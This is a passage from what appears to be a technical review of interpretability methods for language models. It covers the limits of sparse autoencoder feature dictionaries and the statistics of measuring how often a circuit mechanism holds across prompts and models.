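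*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes SAEs for GPT-2 small with between 768 and 98,304 features, of which about 35 to 44 were active on a typical token. Training does not specify what the features should mean, so researchers infer this afterwards from the text on which each feature is active, often by using another language model to write a description.

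The loss rewards directions that rebuild the state from a short code. It does not depend on the model's later layers or output, so it can reward directions the model does not use.

### What a dictionary claim adds

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). A claim to have found the model's feature dictionary can be slightly weaker, but it still requires at least two things that a patch result does not show. The model must use these directions as its units rather than some other set, and together they must cover what it represents at that layer.

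Joshi and colleagues point out that training an SAE establishes neither. Training produces a sparse set of directions that reconstructs the training data well, but other sets might do so equally well.

### One patch, many dictionaries

Suppose a state has two coordinates and a patch changes it from (0, 0) to (1, 1). We can describe this change with either of two dictionaries:

| Dictionary | Change in first feature | Change in second feature |
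|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 | √2 | 0 |

The patch changes two features in the first description and one in the second. But the patched state is (1, 1) in both, so the later layers compute the same output and the patch has the same effect.

The same holds for any number of dimensions. If D is the matrix of feature directions and Q is any invertible matrix, then

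Dz = (DQ)(Q⁻¹z)

For any invertible matrix Q, the dictionary DQ with the code Q⁻¹z gives the same state as D with z. A patch effect depends only on the state, so it can't distinguish the two dictionaries. Only the sparsity penalty in the SAE's loss distinguishes them, and that penalty reflects an assumption about the model, not a result of the patch.

#### What further edits can add

Other experiments can favour one set of directions. Suppose the output is max(x₁, 0) + max(x₂, 0). The experimenter starts at (0, 0) and makes two edits, separately and then together.

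| Edits | First alone | Second alone | Both | Sum of separate effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| (1, 1) and (1, −1) | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The effects add up in the first row but not in the second. This is a reason to prefer the first pair as units only if we expect a model's units to act independently, and they may not. If the output were x₁ + x₂, the effects would add up for both pairs, and we could not use this test to choose between them.

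*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) runs a test of this kind on real SAE features. In one steering experiment, predicting the effect of joint edits by adding the features' separate effects left a residual of 0.64 on new data. Allowing for interactions between pairs of features reduced this to 0.39, so the features did not act independently. Across six SAEs at the same place in Gemma-3 1B, reconstruction error was almost uncorrelated with how often the additive prediction got the sign of an effect wrong (correlations between −0.11 and −0.01 on three tasks). A dictionary can therefore reconstruct states well and still be a poor basis for predicting the effect of changing several features at once.

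#### Too few differences

The number of prompt pairs also limits how many directions patching can test. At one layer and token position, each pair gives one difference between two states, so the differences from n pairs span at most n dimensions. With 200 pairs in GPT-2 small, whose states have 768 dimensions, there are at least 568 independent directions along which no patch changed the state. Patching more tokens adds one difference per token for each pair, but prompts built from the same template tend to differ in similar ways, so these may add few new dimensions.

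A dictionary may contain 16,384 directions in a 768-dimensional space, which takes about 12.6 million numbers to specify, while each patch gives only one number. More prompts would cover more cases, but they would not determine which directions to use as units. Even 768 independent differences, enough to span the space, would fit every dictionary of the form DQ.

The choice of prompts also limits which properties we can separate. Joshi and colleagues describe a variant of the SAE that learns from pairs of samples and, under stated assumptions, provably recovers the properties that vary between them. But if sentiment and topic always change together in those pairs, this variant can't recover either one alone. Similarly, we can't separate the correct name from its position using an IOI pair in which both change together.

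Some mathematical guarantees show that a sparse code is unique only once the dictionary is fixed. In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, Mendoza-Smith (2026) proves that for a certain kind of dictionary, each sufficiently sparse state has only one sparse code. This doesn't rule out a different dictionary, and Mendoza-Smith does not claim that the trained SAEs meet the theorem's conditions.

### Dictionaries of different sizes

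If SAEs found the model's own units, a larger SAE should mostly add units that a smaller one had no room for. Leask and colleagues tested this with eight SAEs of different sizes trained on the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 small. They added features from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measured the change in reconstruction error. The error fell if a feature carried information that the smaller SAE had missed, and rose if the smaller SAE already represented that information in another form.

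Cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, predicted the result fairly well. A feature therefore counted as new if its similarity to every feature in the smaller SAE was below 0.7. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE, 657 were new compared with the smallest. One of these was active on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterparts in the smallest SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3. So the smallest dictionary was incomplete, and the larger ones continued to add new features.

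Some of the other features were narrower versions of a feature in the smaller SAE, which researchers call feature splitting. Others resembled several of the smaller SAE's features at once, because combining features can make the code sparser. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can use six features, two of which are active for a blue square. A larger SAE can use nine features, one for each combination, so that only one is active. This code is sparser, although colour and shape are the simpler units.

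To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the feature directions of an SAE with 49,152 features. This "meta-SAE" described each direction as a sum of an average of about four others. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the original feature from five options 73% of the time, against 20% by chance.

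This is good evidence that many features have meaningful parts, but weaker evidence that the model builds them from those parts. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. A model could also have a real unit for Einstein whose direction happens to lie near those for science and Germany. To decide between these explanations, we would need to test what the later layers use.

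Another problem, called absorption, makes inactive features harder to interpret. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) gives the example of a feature for words that start with "L". If the SAE also has a feature for the word "lion", the general feature may stay off on that word because the specific one already carries the information. The model may still represent the first letter of "lion" even though the "L" feature is zero.

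### Dictionaries from different seeds

An SAE's weights start at random values set by a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs, each with about 32,000 features, on the same MLP block of Pythia-160M. They used the same data in the same order and changed only the seed. They then paired the features of the two SAEs to make the pairs as similar as possible, and counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions were both paired with the same feature in the other SAE, each with a similarity of at least 0.7.

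Two SAEs trained with different random seeds shared only 42% of their features. In Llama 3 8B, SAEs with 131,000 features shared 30%. When nine SAEs were trained on Pythia-160M with different seeds, about 35% of the features in one SAE appeared in none of the other eight. Many of the unshared features could still be described well. One, for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, had a description score of 0.87 out of 1, but its similarity to the feature it was matched with in the other SAE was only 0.10. A clear description of a feature is therefore not evidence that another training run would find it.

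Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, report more favourable results. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 features each on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2. They found that 52% of features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and 10% were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5%. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of runs. The percentages from the two studies do not conflict, because the studies used different models, locations and dictionary sizes, and Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions.

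The unstable features were also active less often and tended to respond to punctuation or fragments of words. Removing a set of stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

The unstable features rarely reappeared in other runs, but the space they spanned did. The main directions of that space in one run accounted for the unstable features of other runs nearly as well as for its own. This looks like the two-coordinate example in a real model, with each seed producing a different set of directions for the same space.

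To check that this could happen, Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty had unrelated directions, and the other 20 lay in the same two-dimensional plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every seed. The features they learned in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time and matched the true ones poorly. This shows that sharing a plane can make features unstable, but not that it accounts for every unstable feature in GPT-2.

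The results depend heavily on the type of SAE. They are for GPT-2 at layer 7, with a similar number of active features per token. ReLU SAEs use a penalty in the loss to encourage sparse codes, while JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each feature.

| Type | Active features | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
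| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |

Explained variance is the share of variation in the states that the reconstruction accounts for. The most stable type rebuilt the states least well. More training helped, but about 8% of TopK features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

Even a dictionary that is identical across training seeds might not contain the features the model uses. If the preference for sparse codes favours a feature for blue squares, that feature may appear with every seed, whether or not the model uses colour and shape separately.

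### Random networks and known features

#### Features from a network that has learned nothing

Another way to test an SAE is to train it on a model that has no learned features to find. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with random numbers. They trained SAEs on both the randomized and original models, then sampled 100 features from each SAE. A language model described each feature from examples, and the researchers measured how well the description predicted which tokens would activate the feature.

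In many settings, the scores for trained and random models were similar, especially in the larger models. In a control where every occurrence of a word got a new random vector, the scores fell close to chance. A random network still receives the same vector each time a word occurs, so an SAE can find an easily described feature for that word.

The SAEs found different sorts of features in the trained and random models. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, while those in random models mostly stayed tied to one or a few. The usual description score does not capture this difference, but stability is better at distinguishing trained models from random ones. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a random GPT-2, most of the stable features disappeared, although many features still had good descriptions.

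#### Recovering known features

Nobody knows the true features of a real model, if there are any. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues therefore made artificial states from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time (*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026). They gave four types of SAE the correct number of features and the correct sparsity.

When some features were much more common than others, as seems to be the case in language models, all four types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true features, and the other three recovered only 7–9%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, another of the four types, explained about two-thirds of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features at a similarity above 0.8.

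TopK's success depends on knowing how many features are active. In a separate artificial test that Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss in their survey, TopK recovered 98.4% of the features with k set to 20 but 23.4% with k set to 50. For a real model, the right k is unknown and probably varies from token to token.

Recovering a feature's direction also doesn't guarantee a working feature. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) notes that an SAE's decoder direction can match a true feature exactly while the encoder never activates the corresponding latent when that feature is present. Editing along the direction might then work well, but the SAE's activations would be useless for telling when the model uses the feature.

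#### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues also compared ordinary SAEs in Gemma 2 2B with versions that could learn less. In one version, the decoder directions stayed at their random starting values. In a milder version, the directions could change, but their similarity to their starting values had to stay at 0.8 or above.

The milder version did almost as well as a fully trained SAE. It scored 0.87 to the SAE's 0.90 for descriptions, 0.69 to 0.72 for finding a single feature that predicts a given property, and 0.73 to 0.72 for editing. The editing test swaps feature values between two subjects, such as Paris and Tokyo, to change one fact about Paris while leaving the others unchanged. Even success in a causal test therefore does not show that an SAE has found special directions.

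However, a similarity of 0.8 lets each direction turn by about 37 degrees, which leaves plenty of room to learn. The version with completely fixed directions did clearly worse. Its editing scores were 0.57–0.62 against 0.72–0.74, and in another comparison its explained variance was 0.58 against 0.85. The results are a strong reason not to rely on these scores, but they don't show that SAEs learn nothing. Korznikov and colleagues likewise present them as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs in general.

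### How much behaviour the error term can carry

The error term can matter even when a dictionary explains most of the variance, because variance measures how much a part of the state varies, not how much the model depends on it. Suppose a state is (10x, y), where x and y are independent and have equal variance, and the output depends only on y. A dictionary with a single feature for the first coordinate explains 99% of the variance but leaves y, and so everything that affects the output, in the error term.

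Something similar can happen in real models where one direction has far larger values than the rest. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an SAE can rebuild this direction accurately and so hide substantial errors in everything else. The paper also reports that the features with the largest ablation effects often just rebuild the dominant direction and tend to change with the seed, so picking features by their causal effect can be misleading.

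Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, measured how SAE error affects behaviour. Their SAEs for Pythia-70M left 1–15% of the variance unexplained. They built circuits for subject-verb agreement from SAE features and included the error terms as extra components. Removing the error terms in the residual stream severely disrupted the model's performance, while removing those in the attention and MLP outputs did less damage. *RelP* (2025), which introduced the circuit-finding method of that name, repeats this finding.

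Larger SAEs may not remove the problem. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the errors of hundreds of SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. About half of the error vector was a linear function of the original state. They think this part includes features that the SAE has not yet learned. In the middle layers they examined, the nonlinear remainder stayed about the same size as the SAEs grew, with the number of active features held fixed.

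This nonlinear part affects the model's predictions. When Engels and colleagues removed each part from the model's state, predictions got worse roughly in proportion to the size of that part. A new SAE trained only on the nonlinear part reconstructed it poorly, and its features were harder to interpret. This suggests that the nonlinear part may contain something other than more features of the same kind.

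*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why even a well-trained SAE can leave a feature out. If the feature varies widely while each direction in the dictionary is inactive, leaving it in the reconstruction error can be a stable solution. A stronger preference for sparse codes makes this easier.

Papers also measure the size of the error in ways that can't be compared. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes the variance that a dictionary leaves unexplained from the share of a circuit's weighted paths that pass through error terms. A claim that a dictionary "covers 95%" is unclear unless it specifies which quantity the percentage refers to.

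The error can distort tests of single features too. To change a feature, an experimenter might edit the code from z to z′ and replace the state with the decoder's output. This also deletes the error, so the measured effect mixes the edit with the damage from poor reconstruction. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend keeping the error:

h′ = h + D(z′ − z)

With this formula, leaving the code unchanged leaves the state unchanged, as it should.

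### The case for SAEs

#### Sparse feature circuits

The circuits that Marks and colleagues found are among the best evidence that SAE features are useful. Fewer than 100 features and error terms accounted for most of Pythia-70M's performance on subject-verb agreement, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. The comparison is somewhat biased towards features, because a single error term can carry a lot of information. Human raters also found the features easier to interpret than neurons.

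One circuit handled sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb must agree with "athlete". Some features detected whether the subject was singular or plural, others detected the boundary of the clause between the subject and its verb, and others promoted the matching verb form. A residual patch could show when information about the subject's number reaches the last token, but not these steps.

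This detailed version had 86 components but a faithfulness of only 0.21, so it missed much of the behaviour. Feature circuits are also not necessarily more specific to their task than neuron circuits, as Li and Subramani found in Gemma 2 2B.

Marks and colleagues then used features to repair a classifier meant to predict a person's profession from a text. In its training data, gender predicted profession perfectly. Someone inspected the features in the classifier's circuit and removed those that seemed irrelevant to profession. On balanced data, accuracy for profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, and the share of answers that matched gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%. Retraining the classifier after the edit raised accuracy for profession to 93.1%. The repair did not require examples in which gender failed to predict profession, or advance knowledge that gender was the problem.

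#### Steering with selected features

To steer with one feature, an experimenter adds a multiple of its direction to the state. The result depends on that direction alone, so it is not evidence for or against the thousands of other directions in the dictionary. The result may also come from a route that the model does not normally use.

A few features can account for much of an effect, but the result depends on which ones the experimenter selects. A feature can be active on text about a topic without making the model write about that topic. In the truth-probe study described earlier, Tiwari and colleagues flipped 18.1% of Gemma-2-9B's answers by removing the probe's whole direction. Removing just 16 of the SAE's 16,384 features, selected for both their alignment with the probe and their influence on the output, flipped 12.1%, or two-thirds as many. Removing 16 selected for alignment alone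 flipped 6.8%.

When the target is already known, a simpler method may do better than SAE features. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss a benchmark on controlling which language Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct writes in. Adding the average difference between states for different languages scored 84.5, while the equivalent method with SAE features scored 42.3. The two methods acted at different layers, so the SAE may not be the only reason for the gap. A fair test of feature steering should include a direct method like this, with the same data and tuning effort.

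SAEs have a clearer advantage when the researcher doesn't know what to look for. Finding a probe or steering direction requires examples of a chosen property, whereas an SAE produces thousands of candidate features without them. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) argues that researchers should use SAEs for this purpose. A candidate is useful here if it suggests a hypothesis that other experiments can test, even if it isn't one of the model's own units.

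#### Better training

Some of the faults described above may arise because researchers usually train a separate SAE for each layer. Much of the residual stream at one layer is carried over from earlier layers, so the SAEs learn the same information repeatedly, and replacing the states at several layers at once can have unexpected effects.

In *ReSAE*, Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) use a linear formula to predict each chosen layer's state from the previous chosen layer's state, and train the SAE only on what the formula misses. They add the prediction back to the SAE's output to rebuild the full state. They compare this method with ordinary SAEs at four layers of Pythia-1.4B.

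ReSAE explained less of the variance than ordinary SAEs at every sparsity level (0.78–0.86 against 0.82–0.90). Yet when each SAE received the model's original states, replacing all four layers harmed the model's predictions less with ReSAE. In the best case, the prediction loss was 2.398, compared with 2.260 for the unaltered model. In a harder test, where each replacement affects the input to the next, ordinary SAEs did better with very few active features, and ReSAE did better with 160 or 320.

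SAE features can also become more stable across training runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from several runs, kept those most likely to reappear, and used them as the starting point for a brief round of training. The resulting SAEs rebuilt the states about as well as ordinary ones and had far fewer unstable features.

These changes make SAEs work better, but they don't settle which dictionary is the model's own. In one respect they make that question harder, because ReSAE describes what is new at a layer while an ordinary SAE describes everything there, and both descriptions can be useful.

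### A useful handle or the model's own units?

A feature is a useful handle if reading or editing it helps with a stated job. It takes different evidence to show that a dictionary is the model's own, meaning that the model computes with the dictionary's features and has no others at that layer.

| Evidence | Useful handle | The model's own dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of an edit | The intended change on new prompts, with little damage elsewhere | The predicted change for features sampled from the whole dictionary, not just the best ones |
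| Comparison | Better than random features, and tested against a direct method | Clearly better than SAEs with random parts and SAEs trained on random models |
| Other seeds and sizes | Not needed if the feature works | The same features return |
| Error term | Kept in place during the edit | Removing it leaves the model's behaviour intact |
| Joint edits | Tested if the job requires them | Predictable from what each feature is supposed to do |
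| Normal use | Not needed | Later layers read these features in ordinary runs |

The gender features that Marks and colleagues removed are good handles, because the edit worked and a person could understand why. None of the dictionaries discussed here meets the standard in the last column. The SAEs for GPT-2 learn different features when their size or random seed changes, and those for Pythia-70M leave out information the model needs.

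About half of the features in GPT-2's layer 7 reappear in at least 95% of TopK runs, and they account for most of what the SAE contributes to the model's predictions. A researcher could reasonably say that these directions are a reproducible property of the model's states under this type of SAE. For the unstable features, the evidence supports a claim about the space they share, but not about the particular directions found in one run.

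## How common is the mechanism across prompts and models?

To measure prevalence, a researcher needs a defined population and a test that each member can pass or fail. With a residual patch, the test might be whether restoration reaches 0.8 on a given prompt. This measures how common the patch effect is, but the mechanism behind it may be less common, because different mechanisms can produce the same effect at one span. A test for the mechanism also has to check its steps.

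### Three populations

| Population | Example of a claim | What to sample |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts from one template | "The patch works whatever names and places fill this sentence." | Names, places, objects and name orders, at random from stated lists |
| Natural inputs that call for the behaviour | "The patch works whenever GPT-2 small has to pick the name that has not been repeated." | Passages at random from a stated body of text, with a rule for which ones count |
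| Models or training runs | "Models of this kind solve the task this way." | Separately trained models |

A sample from one population gives little evidence about the others. For example, someone who tests 100,000 prompts in GPT-2 small has still sampled only one model.

Many studies sample only from templates, which make it easy to produce matched clean and corrupted prompts. *Patch-Effect Graph Kernels for LLM Interpretability* (2026), for example, generates all its prompts from fixed templates, keeps separate pools for training and testing, and resamples within each pool to estimate uncertainty. This is good practice, but the estimate applies only to further prompts from the same templates.

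Natural text is harder to sample because passages differ in length and lack corrupted versions. It also includes passages that a template leaves out, such as those that repeat both names, on which GPT-2 small makes far more mistakes. A result for natural text would depend on how often such passages occur. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues noted in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) that nobody had yet described how Name Movers behave across the whole range of text that models process.

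### An average effect is not a prevalence

A mean restoration of 0.5 can come from very different sets of results. Here are three invented sets of ten prompts:

| Restoration | Mean | Share of prompts that reach 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 on all ten | 0.5 | 0% |
| 1 on five, 0 on five | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.8 on six, 0.05 on four | 0.5 | 60% |

If restoration always lies between 0 and 1, the mean μ does put limits on the share of prompts that reach a threshold s:

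(μ − s)/(1 − s) ≤ prevalence ≤ μ/s

For a given mean, prevalence is lowest when every success scores 1 and every failure falls just short of the threshold. It is highest when every success just reaches the threshold and every failure scores 0. If the threshold is 0.8, prevalence can be anywhere from 0% to 62.5% with a mean of 0.5, but must be at least 75% with a mean of 0.95.

*Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) reports an experiment that copied activations between prompts about different demographic groups. For groups defined by age and political party, patching all 32 heads in layer 11 moved the predictions towards the target group's true distribution overall, but only 59% of individual trials moved in the right direction. A patch with no systematic effect would move about half of them in the right direction. The 59% could therefore reflect a weak effect in every trial, which other influences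 often outweigh. It could also reflect a reliable effect in 18% of trials and none in the other 82%, half of which would move the right way by chance.

Medians can also hide variation between runs. In the replication by Kadu and colleagues, the median change in the Name Mover's effect ranged from 0.52% to 0.88% of its full range across the eight templates, within the 1% limit. But the change was about 1.85% or more in a tenth of the individual runs, and the largest was 6.86%. The result supports the 1% limit for typical runs in each template, but not for every run.

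Worst cases help show what an average leaves out. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) lists the input pairs on which published circuits do worst. In one pair for the docstring task, the full model correctly predicts the parameter name "node", while the circuit predicts "file", a name from the other prompt in the pair, which supplied the activations for everything outside the circuit. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, the 2024 paper also found that the IOI circuit can fail systematically on ordinary inputs.

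### How much can 20 prompts show?

Suppose a patch succeeds on 18 of 20 prompts, or 90%. The usual formula for a 95% interval gives 77% to 103%, which is impossible. The Wilson interval works better with small samples and shares near 0% or 100%:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share, n is the number of prompts, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.9 and n = 20, the interval is about 70% to 97%.

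This assumes that the 20 prompts are independent. If they come from four templates with five prompts each, they probably aren't, because a patch that works on one prompt is more likely to work on others with the same wording. The within-template correlation ρ measures this tendency. It is 0 if prompts from the same template succeed or fail independently, and 1 if they always give the same result. With m prompts per template, the design effect is

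1 + (m − 1)ρ

If ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so the 20 prompts carry about as much information as 20/3 ≈ 6.67 independent ones. Using 6.67 in the Wilson formula widens the interval to about 52% to 99%. This interval is still approximate, because four templates are too few to estimate ρ well.

Adding more prompts from the same four templates hardly helps. With 1,000 prompts per template, the effective sample is still only 8. Twenty templates with one prompt each would give an effective sample of 20, provided the templates are a random sample.

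The correction is needed only for claims that go beyond the templates tested. If the claim is only about those four templates, the researcher can sample many prompts from each and report the four results separately.

Kadu and colleagues had 281 usable runs in their replication, but these came from 24 prompts in eight templates. Treating the runs as independent would have made the evidence look much stronger than it was, so they counted templates instead. All eight passed. If the eight were a random sample of templates, the Wilson interval for the pass rate would be 68% to 100%.

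### Selection bias

Researchers often keep only prompts that the model answers correctly, as Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) did when they traced IOI circuits in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*. This makes sense for a study of how the model gets the right answer, but the measured prevalence then applies only to those prompts. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 prompts correctly, and the mechanism operates on 54 of those and on 6 of the other 40. Its prevalence is 90% among correctly answered prompts and 60% overall.

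Keeping only pairs whose tokens line up causes a similar problem. In the Laya study, 86% of the name spans lined up. If a patch worked on 90% of those spans, the prevalence among all spans could be from 77% (if it failed on all the excluded ones) to 91% (if it worked on all of them). Readers can work out these limits if the researcher reports how many spans were excluded.

A third bias comes from measuring success on the prompts that were used to find the component. Suppose none of GPT-2 small's 144 heads matters, and patching any of them moves the output in the right direction on half the prompts by chance. If the researcher tries every head on 20 prompts, and the heads' results are independent, the best head has a better than even chance of succeeding on at least 16. On 20 new prompts, the same head would succeed on about 10.

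New prompts must also differ enough from the old ones. Kadu and colleagues repeated one analysis with whole donor prompts held out. In 72 of 185 runs, patching from a held-out donor produced the same states as patching from a donor in the training set, so the two sets were not fully separate.

### Intervals that allow repeated checks

An ordinary confidence interval assumes that the researcher chose the sample size in advance. But researchers often look at the results after 100 prompts, run more if the effect is unclear, and stop when it looks convincing. They may also concentrate on cases where they expect the explanation to fail. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Amir Asiaee, July 2026) gives a method that allows both practices.

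1. Choose the population of prompts, the population of interventions, and a score between 0 and 1. For patching, the score is restoration, with negative values counted as 0 and values above 1 counted as 1.
2. If the number of tests n is fixed, a 95% interval extends √(ln(2/0.05)/2n) on either side of the average. A margin of 0.05 requires 738 tests. This formula, called Hoeffding's bound, makes no assumption about how much the scores vary.
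3. To allow a check after every test, divide the 5% error rate among all possible checks. The nth check gets 0.05 × 6/(π²n²), and these shares add up to 5% even if testing never stops. After 2,000 tests the margin is 0.070, compared with 0.030 for a sample size fixed in advance.
4. To narrow the interval, test each possible value m of the true mean with a series of imaginary bets. A gambler starts with $1 and bets on whether the next score will be above or below m. If m is correct, the bets are fair and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%. The interval therefore excludes every m for which the gambler reaches $20.
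5. If some interventions get extra tests, give their results less weight. For example, if a type of intervention makes up 1% of the chosen population but 5% of the tests, each of its results counts one-fifth as much. Some of the tests must always come from the original population, which keeps any single weight from becoming too large.
6. If the researcher scans many components and reports the best, divide the error rate by the number of components.

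The gambler's capital after n tests is

K = (1 + λ₁(Y₁ − m)) × (1 + λ₂(Y₂ − m)) × … × (1 + λₙ(Yₙ − m))

where Y is the score on each test and λ is the size and direction of the bet, chosen before seeing that score. When the scores vary little, a gambler betting against a wrong m wins steadily, so the interval shrinks quickly.

Asiaee applied the method to patches that restore sets of heads in the IOI task in GPT-2 small. These are some of the results with the betting intervals:

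| Heads restored | Mean restoration | Tests needed to show a mean of at least 0.90 | Tests needed to show a mean of at least 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.964 | 110 | 840 |
| 7 | 0.959 | 118 | 1,545 |
| 13 | 0.972 | 102 | 357 |

Without betting, the 13-head set needed 1,875 tests to reach the 0.90 level, and 2,000 were not enough for 0.95. After 2,000 tests, the betting margin was about 0.005. To check the method, Asiaee ran it 500 times in each of several settings, including one where the interval was checked every ten tests and testing stopped as soon as the interval excluded a chosen value. The intervals contained the true mean at least as often as the stated confidence level requires.

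Focused testing, which used a sampler that learned from earlier failures, remained valid but did not save time on average. In an image classifier, random sampling needed a median of 88 tests to show that one simplified network matched the original less than 70% of the time, while focused testing needed 118. To show that a better simplified network matched the original at least 90% of the time, random sampling needed a median of 1,217 tests and focused testing needed 3,800. Each median comes from only five runs.

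The choice of interventions mattered more. Another simplified network kept 256 of the original's 512 units in one layer. It agreed with the original on 99.0% of tests when each unit had a 10% chance of being replaced by its value on another image, but on only 68.9% when the chance was 50%. A precise interval for agreement under one set of interventions therefore doesn't tell us how well the networks agree under another.

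These intervals are for a mean, so they don't show that the answer is restored on 95% of prompts. Given the limits stated earlier, a mean of at least 0.95 implies that restoration reaches 0.8 on at least 75% of prompts. A researcher can measure prevalence directly with the same method by scoring each prompt 1 if it reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise, since the mean of those scores is the prevalence. Counting values above 1 as 1 also hides prompts on which a patch overshoots.

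The method requires independent prompts. Thousands of prompts drawn from four templates will give a narrow confidence interval for those templates, but won't show how common the mechanism is in a fifth.

### Variation across prompts

#### Circuits from resampled data

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured how much the effect of each connection in GPT-2 small varied from prompt to prompt. The standard deviation was often close to half the mean, even when they computed the effects exactly. When they used a common gradient-based estimate, it often exceeded the mean.

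They then tested how this variation affects circuit searches on three tasks, using GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. In one test, they used bootstrap resampling, drawing 100 new datasets from the original prompts with repeats allowed and rerunning the whole search on each. They also tried newly generated prompts and paraphrases.

| Change to the data | Average share of combined connections in common | Average share of prompts on which the circuit and model disagreed |
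|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling | 56% | 44% |
| Newly generated prompts | 79% | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 80% | 15% |

Oddly, resampling the original prompts changed the circuits more than writing new ones did. This may be partly because a bootstrap sample usually gives each search only about 63% of the distinct prompts. The circuits were also less stable in the Llama models than in GPT-2 small.

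Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap is above 80% across at least 100 bootstrap samples. If the list of connections is unstable, it is unclear what a prevalence claim is about. The mechanism itself may still be the same, since *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found that circuits extracted from words of different frequencies can look different and still do the same job.

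#### Families of prompts

Other variation is systematic. Franco and colleagues traced a separate circuit for each IOI prompt, without patching. For each head that attends to a particular token, they looked for a small set of signals from earlier components whose removal would stop the head from attending to that token. They then traced those components in the same way. Their prompts used 15 sentence wordings, with equal numbers of each name order.

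In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups that matched the order of the names, while in Pythia-160M they fell into more groups, which matched the wording. A study that varied the wording but kept one name order would therefore find only one of the two groups in GPT-2 small, but most of the variation in Pythia-160M.

The Name Mover L9H9 takes part in both groups in GPT-2 small, but it receives different signals in each. When the right name comes second in the opening clause, four heads mark it with a signal that a language model described as "second item in a parallel pair", and L9H9 attends to the marked name. When the right name comes first, L9H9 relies on more general signals about sentence structure. The descriptions are only suggestive, because a language model both wrote and judged them, but the difference in signals does not depend on them.

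Here, how common the mechanism is depends on how one describes it. "L9H9 copies the right name" may hold for both name orders, while "L9H9 finds the name by its mark as the second item" holds for only one, which is half of a balanced dataset. Franco and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared English, Spanish, French and Portuguese prompts in a multilingual model. Many of the same components took part in every language, but some of their signals were specific to one language. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* also found that, within single tasks, heads and MLP blocks mostly recurred across prompts but individual neurons mostly did not.

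### Recurrence across models

Tigges and colleagues looked for the IOI mechanism in Pythia models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at many points during training. They used path patching to measure how much of the effect passed through each of the mechanism's main steps. Once the circuit had formed, the expected heads generally accounted for more than half of the effect at each step, and the heads that write the answer accounted for more than 70%.

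The individual heads were less constant. In Pythia-160M, one head started to act as a Name Mover after about 4 billion tokens of training and stopped at about 30 billion, while other heads took over. The smallest model's circuit had no Duplicate Token heads. In the Pythia models, the heads that lower the scores of repeated names helped by suppressing the wrong name, but the corresponding heads in GPT-2 small suppress the right one.

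This is good evidence that the broad mechanism occurs outside GPT-2 small, but weaker evidence about language models in general, because all the Pythia models share an architecture and training data, and checkpoints from one training run are not separate models. Tigges and colleagues used 70 IOI prompts, and they warn that harder tasks may allow a wider range of solutions.

#### Training the same model again

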